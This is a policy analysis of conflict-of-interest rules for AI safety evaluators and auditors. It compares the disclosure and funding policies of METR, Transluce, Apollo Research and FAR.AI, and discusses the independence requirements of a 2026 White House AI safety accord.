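Bak-Coleman gives two examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025 and joined METR, which credits him in its May 2026 report on risks at several AI companies, including OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce, another non-profit evaluator.

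In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic that involved an evaluator who had been discussing a job there. The checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the evaluation worked for the company. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR did not hide them, but the checklist did not reveal them. US government officials must stop working on matters that affect a company once they start negotiating a job with it. Evaluators could easily adopt the same rule.

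None of these examples shows that anyone changed a finding. Cunningham and Hewitt may have been useful because they knew OpenAI well. Readers could have judged this if the reports had prominently mentioned their connection to OpenAI.

Organisations' published rules differ a good deal. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, is one of the more detailed. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives a shorter list, written before Apollo became a public benefit corporation. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* deals mainly with the research non-profit's consulting work for AI companies.

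| Rules | Money from AI companies | Staff shares | Staff consultancies | Former employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | The company tested must not have financial control | Disclosure, including a spouse's or dependant's | Asks only about current work | No specific question |
| Transluce | Allowed, with disclosure | Recusal if significant, including a spouse's or dependant's | Recusal for current work; past work not mentioned | Not mentioned |
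| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees, but no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Recusal for any financial interest | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FAR.AI | At most 10% of revenue | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of the four sets a waiting period. Transluce's policy requires staff to report potential conflicts, which could include a past job, but staff must decide for themselves whether it counts. Adding "in the past four years" to the list of interests that staff must report would close most of this gap.

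METR makes a broader promise to reduce conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. This could cover ties to a former employer or a consultancy, but METR decides which conflicts matter. Its refusal to take money from AI companies or their executives is much more definite.

AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, sets a similar limit on funding. Fortune reported at AVERI's launch that the institute had accepted donations from current and former employees of the leading AI companies who were not executives. Its position on shares held by staff and on their former employers is less clear. AVERI could set a good example by publishing detailed rules on both, since it wants to shape how the industry conducts audits and its founder spent six years at OpenAI.

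Limits on funding from AI companies don't necessarily cover donations from their employees. Transluce received no revenue from AI developers in 2025, but 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. If FAR.AI's 10% cap applied to employees' gifts, Transluce's combined 38% would be almost four times the limit. Transluce deserves credit for publishing these figures, which few evaluators do. However, it counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so it would leave out a gift from someone who had resigned the day before.

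An evaluator can also have ties to a competitor of the company it is testing. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, would assess it from inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment, by Bak-Coleman's reading. Requiring only disclosure seems reasonable for a small stake. If the stake is large, OpenAI could have a fair reason to question harsh findings, and Anthropic's other competitors could have a reason to question favorable ones.

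Journalists sometimes face stricter rules than evaluators do. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars staff from owning AI-related funds or shares in individual companies the publication covers. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company directly. But the rules don't require staff to disclose friendships, a requirement that would be very hard to enforce in such a small field.

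METR is most exposed to concerns about conflicts of interest through its staff's friendships and shared offices. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to disqualify itself under accountants' independence rules, under which, for example, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have a conflict.

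This is partly right. The American rules list spouses, partners who live like spouses, dependants and some close relatives, but not former partners or friends. However, they also include a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would consider the auditor impartial. METR might fail that test for some staff and pass it for others. It could deal with the problem by choosing who works on each report, without giving up its role altogether.

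In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that evaluators and AI companies draw on the same donors and staff. The paper mentions Guidelight, whose co-founder and chief executive, Page Hedley, was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and also worked at Georgetown's CSET and the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. A long career in one field isn't in itself a conflict of interest. Detailed disclosure is more useful here than a ban because it lets readers distinguish a job someone left years ago from one they left recently.

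### The auditors due by the end of 2026

These gaps became more urgent on 29 September 2026, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page agreement calls for internal controls on the most advanced models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

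On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

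The accord says the auditor must be independent, but neither it nor the December commitments appear to define the word. If a former Anthropic executive had opened an audit firm this autumn and still owned Anthropic shares, Anthropic could hire the firm in December, and it is unclear whether the firm would count as independent. The same is true of an auditor who consulted for the company last year or hopes to work there next year.

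Four weeks is also a short time to choose an auditor and investigate its ties. Companies will be tempted to hire people they already know, including former colleagues. Those people may well be capable, but their ties most need checking.

Some relevant standards exist. The accountants' rules cover audits of financial statements, so they don't automatically apply to an audit of a model's safety. AEF-1 was written for AI evaluations, but it is voluntary and has the gaps that Bak-Coleman identified. Firms that certify companies' management systems follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which recommends waiting at least two years between advising a client and auditing it. That waiting period would cover recent consulting work better than most AI evaluators' policies do. But certifying that a company has sensible procedures is different from testing what its model can do, such as whether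 it can break into a hospital's computers.

The European Union is also working on the question. Its AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A workshop report doesn't bind the companies that signed the American accord, but with a shared definition they would not have to meet two different ones.

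Professional auditors have asked for clearer rules. One argued in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This is a serious risk when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, because a quick, friendly audit usually costs less than a thorough one. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, also criticised the accord in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Both auditors have a commercial interest in rules that favour established firms, and Fortune disclosed Desai's alongside the article.

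The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes a stricter test for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under this test, a company should not own or govern the evaluator, pay it according to its findings or have other significant business with it. The last condition could be awkward for Apollo Research, which plans to sell its monitoring tools to some of the developers whose models it tests. The letter also calls for evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts, but its minimum conditions concern organisations more than their staff's past jobs.

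*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that contracts could require evaluators to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, as audit firms must. The six companies could do this before the end of December. When they name their auditors, they could publish who owns each audit firm, what work its lead staff have done for AI companies in the past four years, and whether those staff hold shares in any AI companies or are discussing jobs with them.

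Even with disclosure, a company could still replace an auditor it found too harsh. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by firms they select. It proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and fund their work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also considers how to separate the organisation that pays from the one that evaluates.

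For example, if the six companies each paid $5 million a year into a common fund, the fund would have $30 million a year for audits. An independent body could assign the auditors and decide when to replace them. The companies would keep some power over the auditors because they would still have to provide access to their models, but they could no longer punish a critical report by cancelling the contract. Setting up such a body would take much longer than four weeks, so the first auditors will almost certainly be working for the companies they audit.
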